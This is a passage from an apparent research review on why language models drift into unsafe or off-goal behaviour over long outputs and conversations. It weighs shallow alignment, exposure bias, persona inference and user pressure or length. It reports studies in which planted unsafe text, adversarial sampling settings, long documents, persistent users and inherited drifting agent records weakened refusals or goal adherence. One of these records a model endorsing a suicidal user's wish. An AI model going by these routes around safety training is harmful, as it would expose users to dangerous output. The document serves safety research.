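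The views have similar implications for training. Qi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues trained models to return to a refusal after planted unsafe text, and both groups reported large improvements. We would also expect an improvement under the exposure bias view.

### How often would a model begin?

The main objection to this evidence is that planted text shows what happens after a lapse, not how often lapses occur. Qi and colleagues themselves describe an extreme case in which a model has no chance of producing the first token of a harmful answer but would certainly produce the rest if someone supplied that token. Such a model would fail every test with planted text but never give a harmful answer in ordinary use. The real models came close to this on direct requests. Without planted text, the aligned Llama gave harmful answers to none of the 330 requests, and the aligned Gemma to 2.1%.

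Picking tokens at random can cause the first lapse. Qi and colleagues planted no text but varied the settings that control how the software picks tokens, and the aligned Llama gave harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests. They attribute this to replies that happened not to open with the usual refusal. But they were searching for settings that would make the model fail, so 54.9% isn't the rate under normal settings.

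Planted lapses may also differ from natural ones. The unsafe text came from other models that had lost their safeguards, and it was usually a direct and detailed answer. A model's own first lapse might be a hesitant sentence that is easier to recover from. But a model is most likely to lapse on requests it doesn't clearly recognise as harmful, and it may be less likely to stop on those. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, so recovery rates after planted text could underestimate or overestimate recovery in ordinary use.

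The tests also all start with a request that the model should refuse. Many long outputs start with a reasonable request and stray later, so the model has no reason to refuse at the opening. If safety training reaches only the opening words, little would stop a lapse in the middle of such an output. That would be a serious weakness, but it is an extrapolation from the tests.

In the long conversations that Salmani and Lewis tested, later replies were safe much less often than the first. Shallow alignment can explain why a reply that begins badly stays unsafe, but not why later replies begin badly more often. Each reply has its own opening, so safety training should have a fresh chance to produce a refusal. Something in the conversation must be weakening that opening refusal.

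## The view that the text so far tells the model what kind of speaker it is

The inference view holds that a model treats the text so far as evidence about who is writing. This would explain why later replies in a conversation more often begin unsafely. On this view, each concession is something a permissive speaker would write, so it makes the next reply less likely to open with a refusal. Most of the experiments behind this view measure answers to personality questions or adherence to an instructed goal, and few measure refusals.

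### A mixture of characters

Many kinds of people wrote the text used in pretraining, and a model predicts a passage better if it picks up which kind wrote it. Write k for a character, meaning a type of speaker with settled habits. The model's prediction is then a weighted average over characters:

p(next | history) = Σ_k p(k | history) × p(next | k, history)

The last factor is how character k would continue the text. The weight on each character follows Bayes' rule, so p(k | history) is proportional to p(k) × p(history | k), which is how common the character is times how likely it would be to write the text so far. On this view, training a model to predict text produces something that behaves roughly like this calculation, although nobody programs it in.

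Suppose the speaker is one of two characters, a careful one that lapses in 5% of stretches of text and a permissive one that lapses in 50%. The odds that it is the permissive one start at 1 to 999, and each lapse multiplies them by ten.

| Lapses in the record | Odds of the permissive character | Chance that the next stretch is a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10 to 999 | 5.4% |
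| 2 | 100 to 999 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 999 | 27.5% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 999 | 45.9% |

The first lapse has almost no effect, but the third brings the odds to about even. The table leaves out clean stretches, each of which roughly halves the odds, so four of them more than cancel one lapse.

If the software draws every token from this mixture, though, the average lapse rate does not rise with length. The results are the same as if the model had picked a character at the start and let it write the whole output. About one output in a thousand is permissive throughout, the rest are careful, and the average stays at 5.0% in every stretch. An experimenter who planted three lapses would still see the rate jump to 27.5%. So inferring the speaker from the text so far can make a model self-conditioning without causing safety drift on average. For drift to occur, something else, such as a persistent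 user, has to push the text in the unsafe direction, or the characters have to get worse as the text goes on.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a version of the formula. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions about itself as, say, a narcissist would. Then they measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same character. After N examples, the logarithm of the odds was close to

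b + γN^(1−α)

where b reflects the starting odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The probability changed slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelled off. Predictions for data left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. If α were 0.5 in the invented example above, even odds would take nine lapses instead of three.

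Bigelow and colleagues could also move the tipping point by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state, which had the same effect as changing the starting odds. In the invented example, if safety training made the permissive character a thousand times rarer at the start, the number of lapses needed for even odds would rise only from three to six. However, the experiment used small models and one-word answers. The researchers also supplied the examples, so the experiment did not test what a model does after its own lapses.

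### Anthropic's persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the best-known recent version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow) refines one of them, the Assistant. In their formal statement, post-training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, and the conversation so far narrows it further. That would explain why a model may comply with a harmful request after reading many examples of an assistant complying, since the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

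Marks and colleagues explain unsafe openings in the same way. Once a reply has begun to comply, the most likely Assistant is one that is complying. On this account, the opening words matter because they are strong evidence about the speaker, far stronger than the ten-to-one lapses in the example.

Much of the evidence Marks and colleagues cite concerns what models learn in training. When researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. The effect did not appear when the training prompts asked for insecure code. The code was the same in both cases, but writing it on request implies much less about the writer's character. They also cite findings that examples in a prompt can shift a model's internal representations of traits such as "evil", and that some conversations move models away from their usual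 position on an "Assistant Axis".

If the same logic holds within a conversation, a lapse should do less damage when the context explains it, for instance when the user has asked for a villain's lines in a play. Garbled but harmless sentences should hardly weaken refusals, because they imply little about the speaker's values. The shallow alignment view leads to the same prediction about garbled text, but for a different reason.

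Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and a critical essay, *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, argues that it incompletely describes how AI behaves now and will behave in future. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, offer a rival explanation of sudden shifts in behaviour. They derive the shifts from competition within attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens. Their formula, which does not involve characters, predicted the type of shift in 94% of the clear cases across six models. An abrupt change of behaviour is therefore weak evidence for the character account in particular.

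### Why a model's own choices are poor evidence

It makes sense for a model to infer who is speaking from the text so far when somebody else wrote that text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows what goes wrong when the model wrote it. In the paper's simplest example, there are two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their outcomes, which don't include what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert is equally likely to open either box, and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

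Now the model has to choose. It picks a box at random, reads its own choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty. The true chance is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The correct method is to treat the choice as an intervention, written do(a), which carries no information about the hidden fact. With θ for the hidden fact, a for the choice and o for what the model observes afterwards, the two calculations are:

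- treating the choice as evidence: p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a | θ) × p(o | θ, a)
- treating it as an intervention: p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the factor p(a | θ), which measures how likely the expert would have been to make that choice.

A second example shows how the error reinforces itself. Of five slot machines, the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that treats its own plays as the expert's multiplies the odds that a machine is the best by six whenever it plays it. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds fall only by a factor of three, so even a losing play doubles them. In two of the three sample runs that Ortega and colleagues print, such a model settled mostly on a wrong machine. A model that treated its plays as interventions kept exploring and found the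 best one.

For a language model, the hidden fact could be anything the writers knew or intended that is not in the text, including what kind of people they were. The correct method would keep the odds between the two characters at 1 to 999 however many lapses the model had written, although the user's reactions would still count as evidence. The parallel is imperfect because the prize is in one box whatever the model does, whereas it isn't clear that any hidden fact settles which character the model is. But developers do intend a particular character, and one unlucky draw of a token is no reason for the model to abandon it.

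Training can teach a model to discount its own choices. In the method Ortega and colleagues propose, the model makes a choice, the expert says what they would have done at that point, and training makes the expert's answer more probable. The model's choice stays in the record, but the expert's answers depend on the hidden fact and not on that choice, so the model learns that its choice gives no information about that fact.

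This resembles DAgger, but it addresses a different problem. The practice DAgger provides matters less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, while the self-delusion remains however good the predictor is and however much data it has. Recorded demonstrations generally cannot fix it either. Once the model departs from what the expert did, the recording no longer shows what should come next, and another recording that begins with the model's choice may come from a situation with a different hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues say the problem is negligible when the rest of the text makes the hidden fact obvious. A clear system prompt might make the intended character obvious in this way.

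Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that further training on a model's own attempts also helps. Their model learned to open a padlock with 15 switches by training on games played by experts who knew the code. The last five digits changed from game to game, so the model had to guess them, but it had only seen experts get them right. They measured the gap between the model's predictions of success and its true chance of success. Training on its own games, with the failures marked, cut the gap from 1.39 to 0.18. The model opened the padlock about as often as before (17% of the time, up from 16%), so the gap shrank because its predictions became more accurate. This toy game doesn't directly test refusals, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning could reduce the same error in language models.

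### Drift inherited from another model's record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether agents pick up bad behaviour from the record they are given. They measured how well agents kept to an instructed goal, not whether they refused harmful requests. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio, with a system prompt that told it to maximise profit and ignore carbon emissions, or the reverse. Messages from stakeholders and news reports pressed it towards the other goal. The measure of drift at step t was

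GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S_t − M_t) / B_t

where S_t is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M_t is the money in stocks that work against it, and B_t is the total budget. An agent with 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. The score can return to zero if the agent sells the wrong stocks.

All the newer models stayed at or near zero drift despite the pressure when they ran on their own for 30 steps. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drifted. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model continue one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting runs from step 30 for ten more steps. Several models that had been steady on their own adopted the drift.

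In a separate goal-reversal test, each model continued from its own record. It pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions and ran it for ten more steps. They counted a run as a switch if the average drift from the old profit goal was above 0.8.

| Model | After taking over GPT-4o-mini's record | After its own record, with the goal reversed |
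|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Return to the goal | Switch |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually identifies the goal but pursues it poorly | Switches |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopts the drift | Switches |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually identifies the goal but pursues it poorly | Usually switches |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tends to adopt some drift | Keeps the old goal |
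| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Keeps the old goal |

The failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 in the reversal test would be expected if 15 steps of profit-seeking were strong evidence that the speaker is a profit-seeker. But the model was following its instructions during those steps, so they were not lapses. A model that keeps seeking profit afterwards may have missed the change to the prompt.

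The takeover test has other complications. The newer model inherited a portfolio of the wrong stocks as well as a record, and it had to sell those stocks to get back to zero. In a longer version, GPT-4o-mini first pursued low emissions for 32 steps, as instructed, and then failed to switch to profit when it should have. Most models that took over from it put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, which looks more like a tendency to keep existing holdings than a change of character. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero. The simulation also sent messages praising agents that drifted, so the inherited record contained outside encouragement.

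Menon and colleagues looked for other explanations for the drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3 followed the system prompt better than any model except the two GPTs, yet it was among the models most prone to drift. Failure to put the system prompt above user messages therefore does not seem to be the main cause. GPT-5-mini drifted much less when the prompt stated more clearly that it should reinvest the whole budget, so some of the drift probably came from unclear instructions.

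The effect was also weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told agents to put insured patients first. When models continued from a record in which an agent was drifting from that instruction, only Qwen3 showed much lasting drift. Drift here meant treating the sickest patients first, so following an instructed goal can be very different from behaving safely.

### Would better predictors drift more?

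If drift comes from inference, a model that predicts text better may need fewer clues to infer a character, and so may drift more after the same lapse. On the exposure-bias view, by contrast, a model that generalises better should handle its own mistakes better.

Comparisons between commercial models can't settle this, because the models differ in post-training as well as in predictive skill. *History Anchors* (2026) offers better evidence by comparing models within families. It tested agents on 100 scenarios in which the record already contained three harmful steps. When the instructions also asked for consistency with past behaviour, the larger models in each family tended to shift most towards unsafe actions. But larger models are also better at following instructions, so they may simply have been following the request for consistency rather than inferring a character.

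The same experiment supports the main objection to this view, that post-training can keep the record from changing the Assistant's character. Four leading models given a harmful record chose an unsafe action in none of the 100 scenarios, but did so in 91% to 98% of them when they were also told to stay consistent with the record.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also found large differences between generations. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing a misaligned record about 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Release date predicted the result better than size did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is larger than Haiku 4.5 but slightly older, avoided it about 76% of the time. If predicting text better does make models more prone to drift, newer training seems to have more than offset the effect in these tests.

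In terms of the formula, post-training could do this by making a lapse weaker evidence for the permissive character. Suppose the model learns that the careful Assistant sometimes slips and then corrects itself, so that a lapse is only twice as likely from the permissive character as from the careful one. It would then take about ten lapses, instead of three, to reach even odds between the two. Making the permissive character a thousand times rarer would raise that number much less.

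Post-training might also teach a model to treat its own words differently from other people's, as Ortega and colleagues recommend. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that post-trained models were more certain of the next token after their own text than after text from other models, while base models were not. The difference was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, so the larger models have some way of recognizing their own text. But the experiment did not measure safety, and greater certainty after their own text could just as well lead models to continue a lapse as to discount it.

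Even models that change course after a misaligned record rarely acknowledge what came before. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did so most often, about 48% of the time, and that most models did so less than 10% of the time. On the inference view, a silent return to good behaviour is weak evidence of a careful speaker, but an explicit correction is strong evidence because a permissive speaker would hardly ever write one. Models that admit a lapse should therefore be less likely to lapse again later in the output than models that return to good behaviour without comment.

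## The view that users and sheer length do most of the work

According to the fourth view, most safety drift would happen even if a model's own lapses had no effect on it. Users press for things the model should refuse, and in a long record the model's instructions are only a small part of what it reads. On this view, a lapse is mostly a sign that user pressure or length has begun to weaken the model's safety.

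Persistent users and long inputs can both weaken a model's safety. A user like the one Salmani and Lewis simulated can try a new approach after every refusal, and a long document can make a model less safe before it writes anything. The dispute is over how much drift the model's own text causes beyond these effects. Some of the evidence comes from tests of harmful answers, but the experiments that come closest to separating the causes measure accuracy or how well models follow instructions.

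### How users move a model away from its usual character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far conversations moved three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) from their usual character. A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. The team looked for the direction in these numbers that corresponds to behaving as the Assistant:

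1. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and answered the same questions as itself.
2. Another model judged whether each answer fitted its role, and the team discarded those that did not.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers, which gave a vector for each role and one for the default Assistant.
4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the Assistant's vector.

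The difference is the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on the axis is its average activation projected onto that direction, and a high value means the model is close to its default character. When the team pushed activations towards the Assistant end, the models gave fewer harmful answers to prompts that told them to play a harmful character, so position on the axis affects behaviour.

Lu and colleagues then had stronger models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three tested models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although the users weren't trying to make them misbehave. The results were similar whichever of three other models played the user.

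To find the cause, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the position of the model's next reply. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (measured by R²), but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They concluded that the model's position depends most strongly on the latest user message, not on where the model was before. Requests for practical tasks kept it near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away.

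One of their case studies also suggests that a model can recover after giving unethical advice. A prompt told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it began to give such advice. The user then asked several ordinary questions that called for explanations. Qwen's position returned to the usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, even though its earlier advice was still in the conversation.

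### What the regression leaves open

A user's message is partly a response to what the model has just said. For example, Lu and colleagues list as a cause of drift a message in which the user complains that the model is "still hedging", which a user would only write after the model had hedged. The regression therefore counts information about the model's earlier replies as part of the user's effect. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that user messages depend on the context.

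The regression also predicts from the messages alone, so it doesn't compare the latest message with the model's previous position. Suppose, for example, that a model settles around 10 on some scale in half of its conversations and around 0 in the other half, and stays there only because it keeps reading its own earlier replies. Individual replies vary randomly around these values with a standard deviation of 3. If each user message reveals which half the conversation belongs to and nothing else, it will predict the model's position with an R² of 0.74 and the change since the last reply with an R² of 0. These figures are close to the real ones, even though only the model's own text keeps it in place in the example.

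The link between position and harm has a similar weakness. The team created 2,750 opening exchanges by combining the 275 roles with harmless questions, and followed each one with 440 harmful questions. In Qwen, the further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful. The reported correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. But the instruction to play a role was still in the conversation at the second question, so it could have caused both the distance and the harm. The type of role also mattered, since angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant but the demons gave more harmful answers.

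An intervention gives better evidence. Activation capping stops a model's position from falling below a chosen threshold:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the current position and τ is the threshold. If the position is above τ, the formula leaves h unchanged. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the position back to 5. Lu and colleagues applied this at several layers of Qwen and Llama, which reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

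They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages but applying capping. In one of the original conversations, Llama endorsed a suicidal user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the user's distress and suggested talking to other people.

The user's messages were identical in both versions, so they can't by themselves explain the harmful replies. But the cap applied to every reply, so by the end the capped model had both a corrected internal state and better earlier replies in its context. Removing the cap just before the last reply would show how much those earlier replies contribute.

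### Long inputs that the model did not write

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how long inputs affect safety. It paired 1,543 risky instructions with web documents averaging 5,424 words and gave them to 16 models. Every model was less safe with the documents than without them. GPT-4o's rate of safe answers fell from 73.7% to 40.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 74.2% to 13.4%.

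Part of the fall comes from the scoring. The team ran each long case twice, once with the instruction before the documents and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave safe answers to 89.9% of the short instructions. If each of its two answers to a long case had independently had the same 89.9% chance of being safe, it would have scored 80.8%, a little above its actual 77.7%. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B gives 55.1%, so the scoring can't explain most of that model's fall.

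The content of the documents mattered as well as their length. In a smaller test with four models, documents relevant to the instruction reduced safety more than unrelated documents or random words of the same length. As the team increased the amount of relevant text, two Llama models became steadily less safe. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words but changed little after that. For the GPT models, the content of the text seems to have mattered more than its length.

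None of these records contained earlier replies from the model, so self-conditioning could not have caused the decline. Among safety tests, this is the clearest support for the deflationary view. But a document supplied all at once differs from a growing conversation, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Models may also overlook harmful material in long inputs. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three small models to pick out harmful sentences from lists, which ran to 6,000 tokens at most in the main tests. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the lists got longer. They generally did best on sentences near the beginning, so early text isn't always the first to lose its influence. However, the task tested detection, and a model can recognise harm without refusing to help with it.

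### Whether instructions fade

Attention may also explain the effect of length. At each step, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens add up to 1. If it weighted every token equally, a system prompt of 100 tokens would get half the attention after another 100 tokens, but only about 1% after another 10,000.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) linked this idea to drift in how well models follow instructions, not to drift in refusals. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as always replying in French. Within eight rounds, the copy being tested followed its own instruction less and had begun to adopt the other's.

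They also tracked attention to the system prompt in one part of a smaller Llama 2 model. It stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped between turns. Equal weighting would have produced a smooth decline throughout. They attribute the drop to the user's tokens. In their simplified mathematical model, the tokens that the language model generates stay within a narrow range of directions set by the system prompt, while unrelated tokens from a user widen that range. A single long answer should then do little to weaken the prompt's influence. However, the theorem assumes that the language model's own processing keeps tokens within the range, which is much of what needs to be explained.

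Li and colleagues say they observed only that the two declines occurred together, but they also found that increasing attention to the prompt helped. Their method, split-softmax, replaces the prompt's share of attention, π, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. This improved adherence at least as much as repeating the prompt did, for the same loss on a test of general knowledge. Increasing attention can help even if fading attention did not cause the problem, so the result doesn't establish the cause.

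Later work questions the claim that the model's own text is harmless. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave small models two different prompts followed by the same human-written passage and measured how much their internal states still differed. After t tokens, the difference had shrunk roughly in proportion to t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in the deeper layers. At α = 0.6, ten times as much text reduces the difference to about a quarter. The passage contained no user turns, so the prompt's influence can fade without them. When Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores to offset its shrinking share, most of the fading disappeared. Xiang also found that attention weights were a misleading guide to the prompt's remaining influence, which weakens the earlier evidence from attention alone.

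Xiang also let the models write freely and trained a simple classifier to tell which of two prompts each text came from. After 512 tokens, the classifier could not detect differences in the prompts' details or genre, but when the prompts differed in language, it was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The prompt had set the language of the first words, and the models then continued text already in that language.

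This makes it harder to treat length and the model's own text as rival causes. As the direct influence of the instructions fades, more of their remaining influence has to come through the text the model has written since. This suggests that a record of careful replies could preserve safety instructions, but that the instructions would do less to counteract a lapse late in a long output than the same lapse near the start. Nobody has tested this in Xiang's set-up, which used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

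Tests of whether models keep following instructions in conversation give conflicting results:

- *SEQUOR* (2026) found a consistent decline even when the user set a single constraint in the first turn and never changed it.
- *ComplexIF* (2026) found no effect of length between 4 and 10 user turns. Its estimate was a rise of 0.53 percentage points per turn, with a standard error of 0.46.
- *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off instead of growing without limit, and that reminders of the goal reduced it.

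In tests of factual accuracy, *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) found that the effect of extra turns depended on their content. Misleading turns progressively lowered accuracy in one comparison, while turns of another kind went from harmful to helpful as the conversation grew. If length alone caused drift, its effect should be more consistent. Some versions of the attention account also allow that the model's own text contributes. *Rhea* (2025), for example, attributes drift to early errors that spread across turns, redundant model output that overwhelms the instructions, and a shift of focus towards recent content.

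### Replacing parts of the record

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of the record's content by replacing parts of the record. They measured whether agents kept to an instructed goal in a stock-trading simulation like the one Menon and colleagues later used to study inherited drift. The system prompt told each agent to pursue profit for a while and then return to its main goal of reducing emissions. The replacements were meant to explain the results of tests in which messages also pressed the agent to keep seeking profit after the switch.

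Agents drifted more after a longer period of profit-seeking, but the amount varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it was slow to sell some of those it already held. Distance from the instructions therefore does not always cause drift.

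| What came before the switch | What the agents did afterwards |
|---|---|
| The agent's own profit-seeking steps | Drifted more after longer periods, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly |
| One user message of equal length that repeated a single token | Drifted much less, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell |
| The original user messages, with random strings as the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results | Drifted more as the number of random replies grew |
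| Another model's profit-seeking steps | GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's steps, and Sonnet drifted more after GPT-4o mini's |

The repeated-token result is good evidence against length as the main cause in this task. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the agent's own replies, because the replacement also removed the user's messages and the tool results.

The random-string test comes closer to isolating the effect of the agent's side of the record, because the user's messages stayed in place. Arike and colleagues interpreted the result as a sign that agents copy the pattern of their apparent past behavior. But the strings were not lapses, and the agent hadn't written them. An agent that copied them wouldn't use its tools at all, which the scoring counts as maximum drift. The test therefore suggests that meaningless replies in the record can disrupt later ones, but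 it doesn't show that a model's own lapses lead to more lapses. The exposure-bias view would also predict trouble after garbled text.

As in the goal-reversal test that Menon and colleagues ran, the original profit-seeking steps were not lapses. Arike and colleagues call their evidence for pattern-copying only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The differences in the last row of the table were usually not significant either.

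*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) estimates the effect of the model's replies more directly, although it measured accuracy on questions about videos rather than safety. Six models did worse when they received a question over several turns than when they received it all at once. Deleting their earlier replies before the final answer raised accuracy by between 2.4 and 12.1 percentage points. This recovered only part of the loss, so other features of the conversation also contributed. If safety behaves similarly, other causes do matter, as the deflationary view holds, but the effect of the model's own text is not negligible.

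### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models, by contrast, start with a reply of only blank positions and fill these in over many steps, in an order that can vary. In *TrustLDM*, Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave four such models harmful requests with no planted text. About 1% of the replies were harmful when the models had 128 or 256 positions to fill, and about 14% were harmful when they had 1,024.

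This doesn't mean that length matters without self-conditioning, because such a model's own text still influences what it writes next. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) explain in *A2D* that when the model fills a position, it reads the user's prompt and every position it has already filled, on either side. The models that Mo and colleagues tested also couldn't change a token once they had chosen it, so they kept reading any early mistake.

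Jeung and colleagues also found a version of shallow alignment in these models. They had two aligned models and their base model fill in the same harmful replies, and compared the probabilities at each step. The gap between the aligned models and the base model was large in the earliest steps and then shrank quickly, whether the words were filled in from left to right, in random order or by confidence. The protection seems to depend on how much of the reply is already in place, not on whether the opening words are filled in first.

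The rise from 1% to 14% has other possible causes. The evaluators judged each reply as a whole, so a constant failure rate per token would turn 1% at 256 tokens into about 4% at 1,024, which explains some of the increase but not most. The software also sets the length in advance, and setting it to 1,024 tokens may make a short refusal less likely from the first step. Mo and colleagues found that text quality deteriorated at this length, with repeated or meaningless tokens, so the 14% may not reflect how a model behaves when it writes well.

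These models allow a test that ordinary ones don't. At the benchmark's standard setting, they fill 256 positions in 256 steps, or about one token per step. If they filled several positions at once, each token would depend on less of the model's own text while the length stayed the same. A lower rate of harmful replies would then point to self-conditioning, provided the text was still coherent enough to judge.

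## Do earlier errors cause later ones when length is held fixed?

One way to test this is to correct a model's earlier mistakes while keeping the transcript the same length. If users and length cause most drift, the model's later output should hardly improve, whereas the exposure-bias and inference views predict a clear improvement. The shallow alignment view also predicts an improvement when the mistakes come earlier in the same reply, but it gives no reason to expect one when they are in previous replies. Researchers have run versions of this test on arithmetic, record-keeping and factual claims, where each step has a right answer, so their results measure accuracy rather than safety.

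### A running sum with a rewritten past

Sinha and colleagues chose a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with only the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word is worth −64, the right reply is −7. A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so the score measures how often new errors occur.

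All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fall below 50%. The real models did worse partly because their accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on.

To find out why accuracy fell, the team replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format. In the corrected history every earlier total was right, while in other versions a chosen share were wrong. The team kept the user's messages and the number of turns the same and compared accuracy at turn 100.

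Length explains some of the decline in accuracy, since the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with corrected histories. The cleanest evidence that earlier errors cause later ones is that accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Length can't explain that difference because the histories were equally long.

Experiments on code-writing provide a second, rougher control for length. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), the share of programming problems that small models solved fell by 6.1 percentage points after they saw their own failed attempt. It did not fall after they saw a similar amount of correct code from other problems. The drop appeared in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but not at 7 billion. The two kinds of code differed in subject as well as correctness, so the models may have become stuck on one approach to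 a problem rather than generally more error-prone.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports larger effects. Accuracy fell by between 10% and 42% after one earlier mistake and by between 24% and 62% after five, and models often repeated the same wrong answer. But these drops were measured against a record with no earlier answers, so some of the loss could come from the extra text rather than the mistakes.

### What size and reasoning change

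Larger models stayed more accurate as length increased. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the errors in their history had been corrected. Their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues conclude that making models bigger largely solves the length problem, at least up to 100 turns, but does not solve self-conditioning.

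This favours the inference view over the exposure-bias view. Under the exposure-bias view, larger models should handle errors better if they generalise better. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models' ability to learn a task from examples in their prompt may also lead them to learn from their own bad examples, which is close to the inference view.

The Qwen3 models behaved differently when they reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations:

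- Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right, where ordinary training teaches them to continue the text.
- The software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may think about each turn afresh. When the team read the reasoning, they found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

Gemma 3 models still made more errors after a record containing errors, even when they reasoned step by step as asked. But they had not had the same training to reason as the Qwen3 models, and their records kept the working from earlier turns because they stopped showing their working without it. Either difference could explain the result. A better test would leave the earlier reasoning in a Qwen3 model's record. The answer matters in practice because some systems send earlier reasoning back to the model. These results also don't show that reasoning protects refusals,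 since in some poorly aligned models the internal sign of refusal drops just before the answer.

Gemma 3 12B also kept going for longer when it saw only the most recent turns, and it did better the fewer it saw. This works because the last total contains everything the model needs for the next one, which is rarely true of a conversation. Removing earlier turns also shortens the history and removes errors at the same time, so the result does little to show whether length or errors caused the problem. Prompting models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well because they ran out of context sooner and sometimes made mistakes while checking.

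Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading annotated failures from tests of AI agents. They estimate that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures in the three tests resembled it. Because they didn't alter the agents' histories, they couldn't tell whether making a mistake once led an agent to repeat it or the agent was always likely to make that mistake.

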